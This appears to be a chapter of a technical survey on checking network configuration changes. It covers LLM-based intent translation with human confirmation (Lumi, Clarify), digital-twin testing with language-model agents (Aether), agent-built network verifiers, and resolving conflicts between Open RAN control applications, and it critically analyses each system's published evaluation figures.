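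The confirmation doesn't cover everything that reaches the network. The Nile text in the table gives no traffic direction, but the program in the paper's illustration matches only packets addressed to the dorm. An operator looking for an infected laptop that attacks other computers from inside the dorm could therefore confirm an intent whose program ignores the laptop's outgoing packets. Lumi also looks up the addresses after the confirmation, in a list that the staff supplied at set-up. If the dorm gets a new wing with new addresses and nobody updates the list, the program misses the wing even though the intent is still right.

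### Lumi's results in 2021

Jacobs and colleagues tested the extraction using 200 requests. They wrote 150 and took 50 from policies published by American universities. The model trained on three quarters of the requests and labelled the rest. Its precision, the share of extracted items that were correct, was 0.992. Its recall, the share of items in the text that it found, was 0.969. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.98.

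These scores are per item, but a request is incomplete if the model misses even one. If a request contains four items and the model misses each with a probability of 3.1%, it gets all four right in only 88% (0.969⁴) of such requests. In a second experiment, the team presented 50 new requests one at a time and corrected the model after each mistake. Eight of the 50 needed a correction, and about a fifth did over 30 repetitions. The corrections came from labels the team had prepared, so the experiment assumes an operator who notices every mistake.

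In a user study of Lumi, 26 people recruited through mailing lists for network researchers and campus operators tried five tasks, such as setting a data quota for students in the dorms. Most participants completed four or five. Users confirmed 89.5% of the intents without a correction and another 5.7% after one. In the remaining 4.8%, the correction failed. Lumi had trouble with times such as "from 4pm to 7pm", probably because few training examples contained them. Of the participants, 88.5% said they would use Lumi, alone or alongside ordinary commands.

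### Language models as translators

Lumi can perform only the operations its developers defined, and it needs labelled examples to recognise new wording. A large language model accepts almost any wording and can write device configurations directly, but it can also produce commands that look right but refer to nonexistent equipment or do something other than what the operator asked.

Few of the new systems check for this rigorously. Lira, Caicedo and Da Fonseca (2025), in *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, compare nine earlier projects. Six run tests in an emulated or simulated network, but only one has a step that verifies the generated configuration. Their own system includes verification and uses small models that are trained on manufacturers' documentation and that an operator can run on its own computers. It takes one to five minutes per translation,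 compared with 5 to 7.5 minutes for its predecessor. They also report that LLNet, another system that uses small models, exceeds 88% accuracy, which could still mean an error in about one request in nine.

Adanza, Gifre and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Intent-Based Networking Operations in Network Slices*, connected a language-model agent to TeraFlowSDN, ETSI's open-source network controller. The agent works out whether the user wants to create an intent, explain one or search through old ones, asks for details such as locations and bandwidth, presents a summary for confirmation, and then carries out the operation. In a test with 60 requests of each kind, the agent recognised all the requests to create an intent, 56 of those to explain one and 58 of those to search. The paper's headline accuracy of 93% is the lowest of these three rates, and it does not measure whether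 a new intent has the right content.

The agent can get the content wrong when it turns words into numbers. The paper gives three different values for "low bandwidth": 50 megabits, 20 gigabits and 40 gigabits per second. The largest is 800 times the smallest. If the summary repeats the words "low bandwidth" instead of giving the number, a user will confirm any of these values. The agent also shows the finished data structure before it deploys an intent, so a user who knows where to look could see the number there.

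*AI-driven Intent-Based Networking Approach for Self-configuration of Next Generation Networks* (Hossain and Aljoby, 2026) proposes more automatic checks. A language model writes the policy in a fixed format, and software checks the format and sends errors back to the model until the policy is valid. A language model then compares the policy with the intents already in force. If it finds a conflict, the system tries to resolve it and refers the case to the operator if it can't. After deployment, another check confirms that the policy has taken effect. The system consults the operator only about unresolved conflicts, so it would deploy a valid policy that conflicts with nothing even if the model had misread the operator's intent. The paper outlines a doctoral project and gives no accuracy figures.

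### Two readings of one request

Even a translator that made no technical mistakes would face ambiguous requests. *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations* (2025) gives the example of a university that wants to block ChatGPT's websites in all exam areas during the final exam period. The staff have to write this request as an access control list (ACL), a list of rules by which a router permits or denies packets. Ding's *Towards Intelligent Network Configuration Management with LLMs* breaks a version of the request into a source (OpenAI), a destination (the exam areas), an application (web), a time range (weekdays in May 2025) and an action (deny).

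Suppose the university holds exams in its library in the mornings and reopens it to readers in the afternoons. "During the final exam period" could mean all day on every weekday in May, or only the hours when the library is an exam room. A student revising there in the afternoon could open ChatGPT only under the second interpretation.

Both readings give a valid policy. For either one, a network verifier can prove that the routers deny exactly the packets the policy describes, but it can't establish which policy the operator meant, because it only compares the policy with the configuration. In *Tackling Ambiguity in User Intent for LLM-based Network Configuration Synthesis*, Mondal, Bjørner and colleagues (2025) argue that this problem will remain even if language models stop making mistakes, because no model can read the user's mind. A better model might guess the likelier meaning more often,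 but the operator still has to say which one was intended.

### Reading the policy back

One remedy is to describe the formal policy in plain words and ask the operator to approve it. The description has to be generated from the policy. If a model paraphrases the request instead, it may produce "block ChatGPT in exam areas during the exam period", which the operator would approve under either reading. A useful description would state the details she left out, such as "Drop all packets from OpenAI's addresses to the library, Monday to Friday, 1 to 30 May, 24 hours a day." Seeing "24 hours a day" should make her check whether that is what she meant.

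This works well for a single rule. In an ACL with a hundred rules, the effect of a new rule also depends on the others, because a router applies the first rule that matches a packet. An accurate description of the new rule won't show whether an earlier rule overrides it.

Such overlaps are common. Mondal and colleagues examined 237 ACLs in a large cloud provider's network and found overlapping rules in 69 of them, and 48 of those had more than 20 overlaps. On a university campus with 11,088 ACLs, 37.7% contained overlapping rules with opposite actions. The share falls to about 18.6% after excluding cases where one rule makes an exception to a broader one.

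### Asking about a concrete case

Mondal and colleagues' prototype, Clarify, finds a case that the possible policies treat differently and prompts the operator to say what should happen. In the library example, the question might be whether a laptop there should be able to reach ChatGPT at 3 p.m. on a Tuesday, which the operator can answer without reading any rules.

Clarify asks about the position of a new rule in an existing list. The paper's example is a list that decides which routes a router permits. Its three rules are, in order: deny routes that originate in network 32 (another organisation's network), deny routes to certain addresses, and permit routes with a preference value of 300. The router denies everything else. The operator wants to add a rule that permits routes to 100.0.0.0/16 with a certain tag and sets their cost to 55. The new rule overlaps with the first and third rules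 but not with the second, so there are three possible outcomes for routes that match it:

| Position of the new rule | Route from network 32 | Route from elsewhere with preference 300 |
|---|---|---|
| First | permitted, cost 55 | permitted, cost 55 |
| Between the first and third rules | denied | permitted, cost 55 |
| Last | denied | permitted, cost unchanged |

Clarify shows the operator a route from network 32 and asks whether to permit or deny it. If she chooses "permit", the new rule has to go first. If she chooses "deny", a second question about a route with preference 300 would determine where the rule goes. In general, Clarify uses a binary search, in which each question concerns the middle remaining overlapping rule and eliminates half of the remaining positions. With k overlapping rules there are k + 1 possible positions, so about log₂(k + 1) questions are enough. For a hundred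 overlapping rules, that means at most seven questions.

But the prototype can only put a new rule first or last, so an operator who wants the middle row of the table can't get it, and the question about network 32 alone wouldn't reveal the problem. Clarify also can't yet change or delete rules. When an operator adds several rules in turn, an early choice can make the right result impossible later.

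Clarify checks the new rule itself in a separate step. GPT-4 writes the rule and then, in a second request, a short specification of what the rule should do. The user checks the specification by eye, and Batfish, the verifier described earlier, checks the rule against it. If GPT-4 misreads the request the same way both times, the rule matches the specification and only the user can catch the error. In a test on an invented network, the team built the rules of three routers this way, answering 5, 6 and 6 questions, and found no errors. They call the network simple and say the method needs much more experience with real operators.

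Clarify can compute every possible position of a rule, but no program can list every meaning of an English sentence. In the library example, someone or something has to suggest that "exam period" might mean exam hours. A language model could propose alternative readings, but Mondal and colleagues cite a study in which crowd workers judged only 32% of model-proposed readings of ambiguous sentences to be correct. If the right reading isn't among the options, the question doesn't help, and the operator may settle for the closest one.

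### Invariants that no request may override

A standing invariant can limit the damage when an operator confirms the wrong policy. The university could require that every exam room can always reach the server that holds the exam papers. A verifier would then reject any translation that blocks all web traffic to the library, even if the operator had approved it. The invariant wouldn't help choose between the two readings of "exam period", because both leave the server reachable. Hossain and Aljoby list invariants, trials on a small part of the network and rollback among the controls that deployment would still require.

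*Establishing Trust for Using Natural Language for Intent-Based Networking* (Jacobs, Pfitscher and colleagues, 2025) adds a related check to Lumi, using a machine-learning classifier that compares each new intent with those already deployed. In the paper's example, the network already inspects traffic for the dorm, and the operator asks to block UDP traffic for the servers. The two paths share some links, so the new rule would also block UDP traffic for the dorm. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.947 on 213 pairs of real campus policies, but only about 0.8 on 1,221 pairs that mixed policies from different universities.

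When the classifier finds a conflict, the operator decides whether to keep the new intent or the old one. An earlier intent therefore protects the network less than an invariant does, because one wrong decision by the operator can remove it. The researchers accept that a learned classifier will always miss some conflicts and say that operators still need formal verification. They also argue that newer language models don't solve the trust problem, since operators can't tell why a model makes its mistakes.

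### Whether people notice a wrong translation

Lumi's user study is the main evidence here on how people behave at the confirmation step, but it measures how often users accepted Lumi's translations, not how often the translations were correct. If Lumi mistranslated 100 of 1,000 requests, users who checked carefully would accept 90% of the translations, and users who clicked "yes" without reading would accept all of them. The 89.5% acceptance rate that Jacobs and colleagues report could therefore come from good translations and careful users or from worse translations and less careful users. Some users noticed errors, since they corrected Lumi when it missed the word "dorms", but the study doesn't count the errors users overlooked.

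To measure this, researchers could plant wrong translations and count how many the participants catch. The evaluations of Lumi, Clarify and the TeraFlowSDN agent don't report such a test. Cui and colleagues worry about automation bias, which could also affect an operator reviewing her own request. Knowing what she meant helps her spot a missing dorm, but may also lead her to read her own meaning into a vague summary.

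The test would need participants with different levels of skill. Jacobs and colleagues hoped that home users could one day use a system like Lumi, and *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025) also describes a system for people without network expertise. Such a user could probably say whether her daughter's tablet should work after 9 p.m., but she is less likely to notice a wrong address range.

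Some designs ask for confirmation only when a change seems risky. In *IntAgent*, Soliman, Refaey and colleagues (2026) describe an agent for 5G core networks that requests human approval for critical actions. According to the paper's text, the agent asks before any change that could affect the network, but in the pseudocode it runs a tool first and asks for confirmation if the result shows a safety violation. The researchers tested the agent on two requests and report that its model, small by current standards, hallucinated regularly.

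Adanza and colleagues rely on the user's confirmation to catch the agent's remaining errors, but suggest removing it in future to make the system fully automatic. The controller would still check whether the network has enough capacity for the request. If the agent requested 40 gigabits per second for a user who wanted 50 megabits, the request would pass this check as long as the capacity was available.

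## Aether: testing changes in a digital twin of the network

TeraFlowSDN's capacity check covers one property of a new connection. An operator can test many more on a network digital twin, the synchronised copy of the network that ETSI suggests for trying out an intent handler's actions. The twin has the same role as the world model in guaranteed-safe AI. Researchers at the router maker Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom have built a system in which language-model agents choose the tests and run them on a twin. *Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and first results.

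### Four kinds of twin

Auge and colleagues compare four ways to copy a network. Fidelity is how closely the copy behaves like the original.

| Kind | How it works | Fidelity | Scale | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal model | A program such as Batfish computes packet paths from the configurations | Low to medium | High | Covers routing and filters but not traffic |
| Simulation | A program imitates traffic crossing the network, with statistical shortcuts | Medium | Medium | Needs the topology and forwarding tables from another tool |
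| Emulation | Real router software runs on ordinary computers | High | Low | Needs a lot of computing power and time |
| Physical replica | Real routers run in a laboratory | Highest | Lowest | Copies only a small part of the network |

At the four-site company, a formal model would catch the mistyped 10.200, and a simulation would show packets lost on the overloaded South link. An emulation could show that a new software version on South's router handles a command differently from the old version. Only a physical replica would show that the router's forwarding chip has too little memory for the new table.

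Emulating a network accurately takes a lot of memory. Software images from the main switch manufacturers need between 1 and 16 gigabytes each, so emulating a thousand switches at 8 gigabytes each would take 8,000 gigabytes.

Microsoft emulated only part of the network. *CrystalNet* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) proposes testing network operations in advance, because buggy device software or a configuration error can quickly cause a large outage. The system runs manufacturers' software on virtual machines in the cloud. It draws a boundary around the devices an operator wants to change, chosen so that leaving out everything beyond it should not affect the result. Slides from a talk at NANOG (2019), a forum of North American network operators, describe a replica of about 5,000 routers built with Microsoft's Open Network Emulator. Engineers had more than 30 regions to migrate, and could use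 the replica to rehearse the whole procedure step by step, reset it and try another version.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, concluded that CrystalNet's boundary would not be safe in its own network. In *Crescent*, Gao, Abhashkumar and colleagues (2024) analysed about a hundred of the company's incidents, a third of which came from network changes. CrystalNet's method assumes that routers rarely shorten or rewrite the list of networks that a route has passed through, but such rewriting had caused 15% of ByteDance's incidents. The method also mostly extends the boundary upwards, towards the core of the network, which is not enough for the 55% of incidents that involved several data centres. A tenth of the incidents had both features, so the boundary could have missed about 60%. The sample is small and comes from one company. ByteDance's own emulator, Crescent, includes less than 2% of the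 network's devices. It covers every core device, because over 90% of the change-related incidents happened in the core, and a sample of the other devices.

One of ByteDance's incidents shows why real router software matters. An operator took traffic off a switch by disabling a group of its neighbours, then re-enabled the group. On that manufacturer's switches, disabling a group also deletes the lines that assign neighbours to it, and re-enabling it doesn't restore them. One link therefore lost a rule that made its route look longer than it was, and all the traffic moved to that link and congested it. A formal model would miss this unless someone had already written that behaviour into it, and such manufacturer-specific behaviour contributed to 30% of ByteDance's change-related incidents. Around mid-2022 the company made Crescent mandatory for critical changes. Incidents per thousand changes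 have fallen since it introduced Crescent in late 2020, though other improvements in those years may have contributed.

Standards work treats the twin as part of a closed loop. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Network Digital Twin (NDT)*, an informational draft from the IRTF's network management group, describe a twin as having five elements: data, models, a mapping between the real network and its copy, interfaces, and the logic that uses them. In their example, as in ETSI's, an inner loop tries remedies on the twin until it finds one that works. They refer to ETSI's zero-touch group, whose framework builds closed loops from separate services for data, analysis, decision and control. A twin can supply some of these services. An operator could also use a twin in 3GPP's feasibility check for intents. Trying a change on a twin carries no risk for customers, and the draft calls the twin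 a "risk-free environment", but acting on the result is risky if the twin is wrong.

### How Aether handles a change

Aether stores the network as a knowledge graph, a database of items and the connections between them. The bottom layer holds the devices, and the layers above it hold their interfaces, routing, access lists, raw configurations and performance. Software periodically collects the data from the devices or from the operator's network controller and translates each manufacturer's format into a common one.

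Several tools work with this graph. Batfish checks packet paths and filters, and can compare two versions of the network. A simulator and a neural network called RouteNet each estimate delay and packet loss for a given traffic demand. Another tool looks for unusual settings, and a simple query checks that all links allow the same packet size. Aether's twin thus combines a formal model with simulation, and the team plans to add emulation.

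One incident the team used to test Aether involved a summary route, with which a router announces one large block of addresses in place of the many small blocks behind it. This keeps other routers' tables short. The operator moved the summary to a different router, which announced the large block but had no routes to the small blocks behind the old router. The core routers split their traffic between two paths, so half of the traffic flows reached the new router, which dropped them.

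With Aether, a change like this goes through these steps:

1. An engineer describes the change in a ticket. The assistant agent, which talks to the engineer, passes the ticket to the other agents.
2. The impact agent works out which devices and layers the change affects, and whether it could interrupt or slow the service.
3. The planning agent writes a list of tests. Here they could include that the new router announces the large block, that it doesn't announce the small ones, and that unrelated traffic still arrives.
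4. The engineer, or software outside Aether, writes the new configuration.
5. Aether makes a copy of the graph with the new configuration in it, and Batfish computes the resulting forwarding tables.
6. The testing agent selects a tool for each test, runs it and reports the results.
7. If a test fails, the engineer can revise the configuration and start the tests again. If all pass, a person decides whether to deploy it.

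A fifth agent translates the other agents' questions into queries on the graph. In the manual process that Auge and colleagues use as a baseline, a change advisory board, a panel that reviews proposed changes, approves the test plan and later the results. Aether keeps the final approval step but does nothing after it, so the operator needs other tools to undo a bad change.

The copies work like versions in git. If the live network changes in the same layer while the engineer is still testing, Aether has to combine the two changes and repeat the affected tests. As long as both changes go through Aether, this deals with the problem Statesman was built for, where two changes are safe separately but not together.

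The language models don't compute packet paths, which makes their mistakes easier to contain, but the models can still leave out a test or call a tool with the wrong settings. The planning agent derives the tests from the ticket, not from a fixed list of invariants, so an omitted test can let a fault through. An operator could catch some of these faults by also checking a few fixed invariants on every change.

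### What the evaluation measured

The team first wrote eight changes, such as updating a firewall or replacing one Internet provider's link with another's, each in a correct and a faulty version. A network expert, with help from generative AI, prepared the inputs and the right answers. The researchers also had a language model rephrase each request in three ways, and ran every combination ten times. They then rebuilt two real incidents from an unnamed major Internet provider on a laboratory replica with 25 routers and over 30,000 lines of configuration. One involved the summary route. In the other, two parts of the network passed each other's routes back and forth as their own, and packets looped.

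| | Eight written changes | Looping incident | Summary-route incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty versions blocked | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 64% | 57% | 90% |
| Precision for the main fault | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Experts' requirements covered | not reported | 91.7% | 95.6% |
| Average time | 223 seconds | 414 seconds | 395 seconds |

The 100% error detection in the paper's abstract therefore comes from two faults that the agents tested repeatedly. Two of the eight written changes have the same kinds of fault as the incidents, so the incidents are not an independent test either. The 94% is an average across the eight written changes. Aether caught every faulty version of six changes, 90% for the firewall update, and only 60% for a router maintenance job with a broken backup path.

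Precision is the share of blocked versions that were faulty. With equal numbers of correct and faulty versions, a gate that blocked everything would catch every fault and have a precision of 50%. Aether's 64% means that it also blocked slightly more than half of the correct versions. If the researchers used the same balance for the looping incident, Aether blocked about three quarters of the correct versions there. The figure for the main fault is better because it counts only the test that could catch the planted error. The researchers knew which test that was, but an engineer with a real change doesn't. If half of her correct changes raise an alarm, she may start to ignore the alarms.

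Coverage is the average share of requirements that the test plans include, based on a list that experts wrote with the help of reports on the incidents. The list for the looping incident has three items, and a quarter of the runs left out the check that packets cross the network from end to end, so coverage was 1 − 0.25/3, or 91.7%. That check is the closest of the three to what customers would notice, but the other tests still caught the fault.

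The times of 6.9 and 6.6 minutes are measured from the request to the answer, and running the tools takes a little over half of that time. Auge and colleagues say this is much faster than manual testing in a laboratory, but they didn't time any engineers. They also didn't compare Aether with other validation tools, citing a lack of public data.

All five agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Most of the false alarms in the incidents came from the agent that queries the graph, because it wrote faulty queries or misread the answers. A newer model might make fewer such mistakes. In the tests of individual agents, a language model compared their answers with the expert's and scored them from 0 to 1. The agents' average scores were above the pass mark of 0.7.

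### How a twin goes wrong

A twin can be out of date between rounds of data collection. If it collects data every hour, it can show a link at full capacity for up to an hour after that capacity has halved. Old capacity records would likewise have led the gate at the four-site company to approve proposal A.

*Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026), a simulation study of control applications in radio networks, creates this kind of error deliberately. The live network and the twin are both simulated with the same model, but the twin assumes a different transmission power for the neighbouring cells. The twin's forecasts match the live results exactly when there is no difference in power, and they get worse as the difference grows. If the twin assumes 3 dB too little, it calculates half the actual interference from those cells and overestimates the speed that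 phones will get. Real twins are harder to correct because they can be wrong about many things at once.

A twin may also lack a feature that the network uses. Aether's developers had to extend Batfish before it could handle the provider's configurations. Among other features, they added support for summary routes and for passing routes between parts of a network, the two mechanisms behind the incidents. Aether's good results on those incidents are therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a feature that nobody has added yet.

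Traffic load is hard to reproduce in any twin except a physical replica. Batfish doesn't model it. An emulator runs router software without the router's forwarding chips, so it can't show how the real device handles hundreds of gigabits per second. A simulator models load using traffic figures that someone has to supply, so it misses any surge those figures leave out. At ByteDance, two thirds of incidents had causes other than network changes, such as traffic bursts, lost capacity and failed devices, so testing changes on an emulator would not have prevented them.

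*A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026) describes a way to check a twin against the real network. Before testing, the operator chooses the measurements that matter, a tolerance for each, such as a median delay within 1 millisecond of the real one, and which runs to discard as failed. She then runs the same command at the same time on the network and the twin, keeps the raw output and compares the results. This can show that the twin matches the current network, but a gate depends on the twin matching the network after the change, which can't be measured beforehand.

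### Teaching a verifier new features

An emulator supports every feature the router software does, but each run shows only one outcome, for one configuration and one set of failures. A formal model can cover all failures at once, but only for the features that someone has programmed. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever, ETH Zürich, 2026) tries to combine the two by having an AI agent correct the model until it agrees with the emulator. The paper cites a survey that found missing features were operators' most common objection to verifiers, and that proposed using emulation in place of models.

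The verifier describes the network as logical constraints and gives them to a solver, a program that determines whether any set of values satisfies all of them. The developers start with a collection of test scenarios. Each scenario is a configuration plus one environment e, such as a failed link. The loop then runs as follows:

1. A trusted program, called the oracle, computes the routes for each scenario. It can be an emulator.
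2. The solver checks two conditions. Here r is a route from the oracle and r# is the same route in the model:
   - e ∧ ⋀(r = r#) must have a solution, which means that the model allows the oracle's result.
   - e ∧ ⋁(r ≠ r#) must have no solution, which means that the model allows no other result.
3. If either condition fails, a coding agent receives the scenario and the oracle's routes and edits the model. All the scenarios then run again, in case the edit broke something else.
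4. When everything passes, a second agent reads the model's code and writes new scenarios to expose errors. The loop ends when it finds nothing further to test.

Suppose the link from North to the data centre fails, and the oracle reports that West now sends its traffic through South. A model that doesn't allow the route through South fails the first condition. A model that allows it but also lets West keep sending to North fails the second.

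The team started with a verifier of about 3,000 lines of code and added three features. OSPF areas divide a large network into parts, so routers need full details only of their own part. Route reflection lets a few routers pass routes on to the others, so not every pair needs a direct session. L3VPN over EVPN keeps several customers' private networks separate on shared routers. The team used two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, separately as the coding agent.

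| Feature | Oracle | Coding agent | Scenarios at start and end | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSPF areas | Batfish | Opus | 316, 544 | $41.80 |
| OSPF areas | Batfish | Sonnet | 316, 648 | $35.80 |
| Route reflection | Batfish | Opus | 484, 600 | $30.10 |
| Route reflection | Batfish | Sonnet | 484, 600 | $18.70 |
| L3VPN over EVPN | Emulated routers | Opus | 508, 596 | $37.20 |
| L3VPN over EVPN | Emulated routers | Sonnet | 508, 582 | $25.00 |

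All six runs ended with a model that passed every scenario, and people inspected only the end result. A smaller language model, Haiku 4.5, failed at all three tasks. For route reflection, the coding agents first compared competing routes in the order set by the published standard. The routing software that Batfish was modelling uses a different order, and the failed scenarios led both agents to adopt it.

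Models that pass the same tests can differ in speed. The researchers used each finished model to prove that a network stays connected after the loss of any one link. For an 18-router network with OSPF areas, Sonnet's model took 0.16 seconds, while Opus's had produced no answer after 20 minutes, which would be too slow for checking urgent repairs. After the researchers told the Opus agent to make its model scale and gave it a measure of the model's size, the time fell to 0.4 seconds.

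Passing the tests doesn't prove that the model is correct, only that it agrees with the oracle on a few hundred scenarios. A network with 30 links has 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations of working and failed links for each configuration. When the finished verifier reports that a change is safe under every failure, the claim depends on the model being right in cases that nobody tested. In five of the six runs, newly written scenarios exposed errors in a model that had passed all the earlier ones. The second agent stops when it has no new scenarios to propose, and more errors may remain. The oracle can also be wrong. Two of the features rest on Batfish, which is itself a model that people wrote, so the new verifier would copy any mistake Batfish makes about them. The tests compare only the routes on which the routers finally settle, so they can't improve how the verifier handles brief routing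 loops during a change or overloaded links.

Protogeros and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and point out that handwritten verifiers don't come with proofs either. Developers of those verifiers also rely on tests, expert review and comparison with real or emulated networks. To check how thorough a set of tests is, the researchers suggest deliberately altering one piece of the model, a method borrowed from hardware and software verification. If every scenario still gives the same result, the tests never exercised that piece.

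## Conflicting control applications in Open RAN

Aether takes several minutes to test one change to a router, but in an Open RAN mobile network, programs from different suppliers can change the settings of one base station many times a second. Most of these settings affect radio signals, which Batfish doesn't model. The programs can also work against each other, as load balancing and handover optimisation did in 4G when both adjusted the same offset.

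### Two controllers and their applications

A traditional base station comes from one manufacturer, which also writes its control software. The O-RAN Alliance, a consortium of operators, suppliers and academic partners, writes specifications that split the base station into units with open interfaces, so an operator can combine equipment and software from different companies. The design adds two controllers that run control applications. The faster controller runs xApps, which act on timescales from 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and the slower one runs rApps, which act on timescales longer than 1 second. Many of these applications use machine learning. For example, an rApp might switch off base stations at night, while an xApp decides how much capacity each group of users gets.

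A base station divides its spectrum into resource blocks, and a group of users with more blocks can receive more data. In *PACIFISTA*, Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) ran two control applications, called xApps, that both set how many of 50 blocks went to broadband users. The first aimed for high speed and delivered a median of about 4 megabits per second on its own. The second aimed to save energy and assigned only about 5 blocks. When both ran together, the number of blocks jumped back and forth. Speed fell to about half of what the first xApp had delivered alone, and the base station used more blocks than the second had used alone, so neither reached its goal.

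The O-RAN Alliance distinguishes three kinds of conflict:

- Direct: two applications set the same parameter, as in this experiment.
- Indirect: the applications set different parameters, but the operator can observe how these affect each other or the same result. For instance, an rApp reduces a cell's bandwidth and power to save energy, while an xApp requests many blocks for video. Both affect the speed that users get.
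- Implicit: the applications set different parameters, and nobody can observe the link between them. Suppose an rApp tilts an antenna, and a new building reflects the signal into a distant cell. The xApp there measures more interference and has no record that connects it to the antenna.

Indirect and implicit conflicts differ only in what the operator knows. Once engineers discover the reflection, the conflict becomes indirect.

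### How PACIFISTA scores a conflict

PACIFISTA, which researchers at Northeastern University and Deutsche Telekom developed, assesses applications before an operator installs them. It works in six steps:

1. Profile. Each application runs in a test environment, such as an emulator or a digital twin. The tests cover several conditions, which specify the base stations, the phones' movement and traffic, and the parameters that the application doesn't control.
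2. Summarise. For each parameter and performance measure, software computes F(x), the share of samples at or below the value x.
3. Detect. Software draws a graph that links applications to the parameters they set, and parameters to the measures they affect. If two applications set one parameter, they are in direct conflict. If they affect one measure through different parameters, the conflict is indirect or implicit.
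4. Compare. Software computes how far apart the two applications' distributions are.
5. Score. It averages the distances for the performance measures that matter to the operator. The result is a severity between 0 and 1.
6. Decide. The operator sets a tolerance and ranks the applications. PACIFISTA installs those without conflicts, then goes through the rest by rank. It installs each one only if its severity with every application already chosen is within the tolerance.

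Step 4 uses two distances. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two curves, max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|. The area distance is √((1/L) ∫ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| dx), where L is the width of the range of x. Suppose one xApp always assigns 20 blocks, a second 25 and a third 45, on a scale from 0 to 50. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from the first xApp to each of the others is 1, because each xApp always assigns a different fixed number of blocks. The area distance from the first xApp is √(5/50) = 0.32 to the second and √(25/50) = 0.71 to the third. Brach del Prever and colleagues therefore use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance to detect conflicts and the area distance to grade them.

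The test of the method used an emulated base station in Rome with six phones. Five of the eight xApps drew a random number of blocks every 250 milliseconds, each around a different average. The table compares xApp 1 with the other four of these, using the area distance for broadband users. The severity is the average of the distances for waiting data and throughput.

| Paired with xApp 1 | Blocks assigned | Data waiting to be sent | Throughput | Severity | Allowed at 0.25 | Allowed at 0.5 |
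|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xApp 2 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.21 | yes | yes |
| xApp 3 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.35 | no | yes |
| xApp 4 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.33 | no | yes |
| xApp 5 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.59 | no | no |

Running xApp 2 alongside xApp 1 reduced broadband users' throughput by 16.4%, and running xApp 5 reduced it by 31.8%. An operator with the stricter tolerance of 0.25 would therefore still accept the 16.4% loss. The severity has no unit, so the operator can't tell from a tolerance how much speed customers will lose. Brach del Prever and colleagues planned to work on predicting that loss before installation, and *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026) addresses the same problem.

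Direct conflicts were not always harmful. For users who need fast responses but send little data, xApps 1 and 5 assigned completely different numbers of blocks, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 1. The amount of waiting data hardly differed, because even the smaller share was enough. The other three xApps were learned controllers with a shared goal, and two of them controlled the same block shares, but their throughput curves were never more than 0.14 apart.

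The ranking of xApps can affect which ones PACIFISTA refuses as much as their scores do. With a tolerance of 0.5, PACIFISTA refuses xApp 5 if xApp 1 is ranked first, and xApps 1 and 2 if xApp 5 is ranked first.

### What the profiles leave out

The experiments are small and did not test learned xApps with opposed goals. The opposed xApps were random number generators, and the learned ones all had the same goal. One published score also looks like a mistake. The severity between xApps 4 and 5 is 0.00, but if their results were identical, their scores against xApp 1 would be equal, and those are 0.33 and 0.59.

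A more basic problem is that a distribution contains no information about timing. Suppose one xApp assigns 10 blocks in even seconds and 40 in odd seconds, and another does the reverse. Their distributions are identical, so the distance between them is zero, although the xApps disagree at every moment. PACIFISTA can also profile two applications running together as if they were one, which would reveal the conflict. But ten applications form 1,013 groups of two or more, and each group needs tests under every condition.

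PACIFISTA checks applications at installation and doesn't check the individual changes they make. The operator undoes a bad decision by removing the application. People set the tolerance, the ranking and the conditions of interest, and an application that passes can act several times a second without approval.

### Resolving conflicts while the applications run

Other schemes work on the live network. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) describes one that runs inside the faster controller. A monitor compares each performance measure with its target. When a measure misses its target, a detector looks up the parameter that an xApp changed most recently and classifies the conflict using fixed rules or a learned model. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) gives definitions that such rules can use. Incompatible requests for one parameter are a direct conflict.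 A conflict is indirect if the controller's tables link the changed parameter to a measure that belongs to another xApp, and implicit if the tables don't contain the effect.

Such a scheme, like the after-the-fact checks on self-organising functions, detects a conflict only after performance has dropped, and it can attribute the drop to the wrong change. According to the overview in *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026), Adamczyk and Kliks instead intercept the xApps' control messages. This can stop a change before it takes effect, but only when the conflict is direct or indirect.

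Once a scheme has found a conflict, it still has to choose a value for the disputed parameter. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2023), in *Conflict Management in the Near-RT-RIC of Open RAN*, use Nash's social welfare function from game theory, which picks the value that maximises the product of the applications' utilities. For example, if the speed xApp's utility is x/50 for x blocks and the energy xApp's is (50 − x)/50, the product is 0.09 at 5 blocks and 0.16 at 40 blocks, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at 25 blocks.

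Multiplying the utilities, rather than adding them as Corybantic does with its dollar values, keeps an application from gaining influence by scaling up all its figures. If it multiplies them by ten, every product grows tenfold and the same value still wins. An application can still skew the result by changing the shape of its curve, for example by reporting zero utility for anything below 40 blocks.

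A later version, QACM, also respects each xApp's minimum needs, according to *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (2024). If the speed xApp needs at least 30 blocks, the best permitted value in the example is 30. Unlike PACIFISTA, these schemes let both applications run, but they must predict how each value would affect performance. Wadud and colleagues tested the first version on a theoretical example. Brach del Prever and colleagues point out that QACM's tests used only a simplified simulation.

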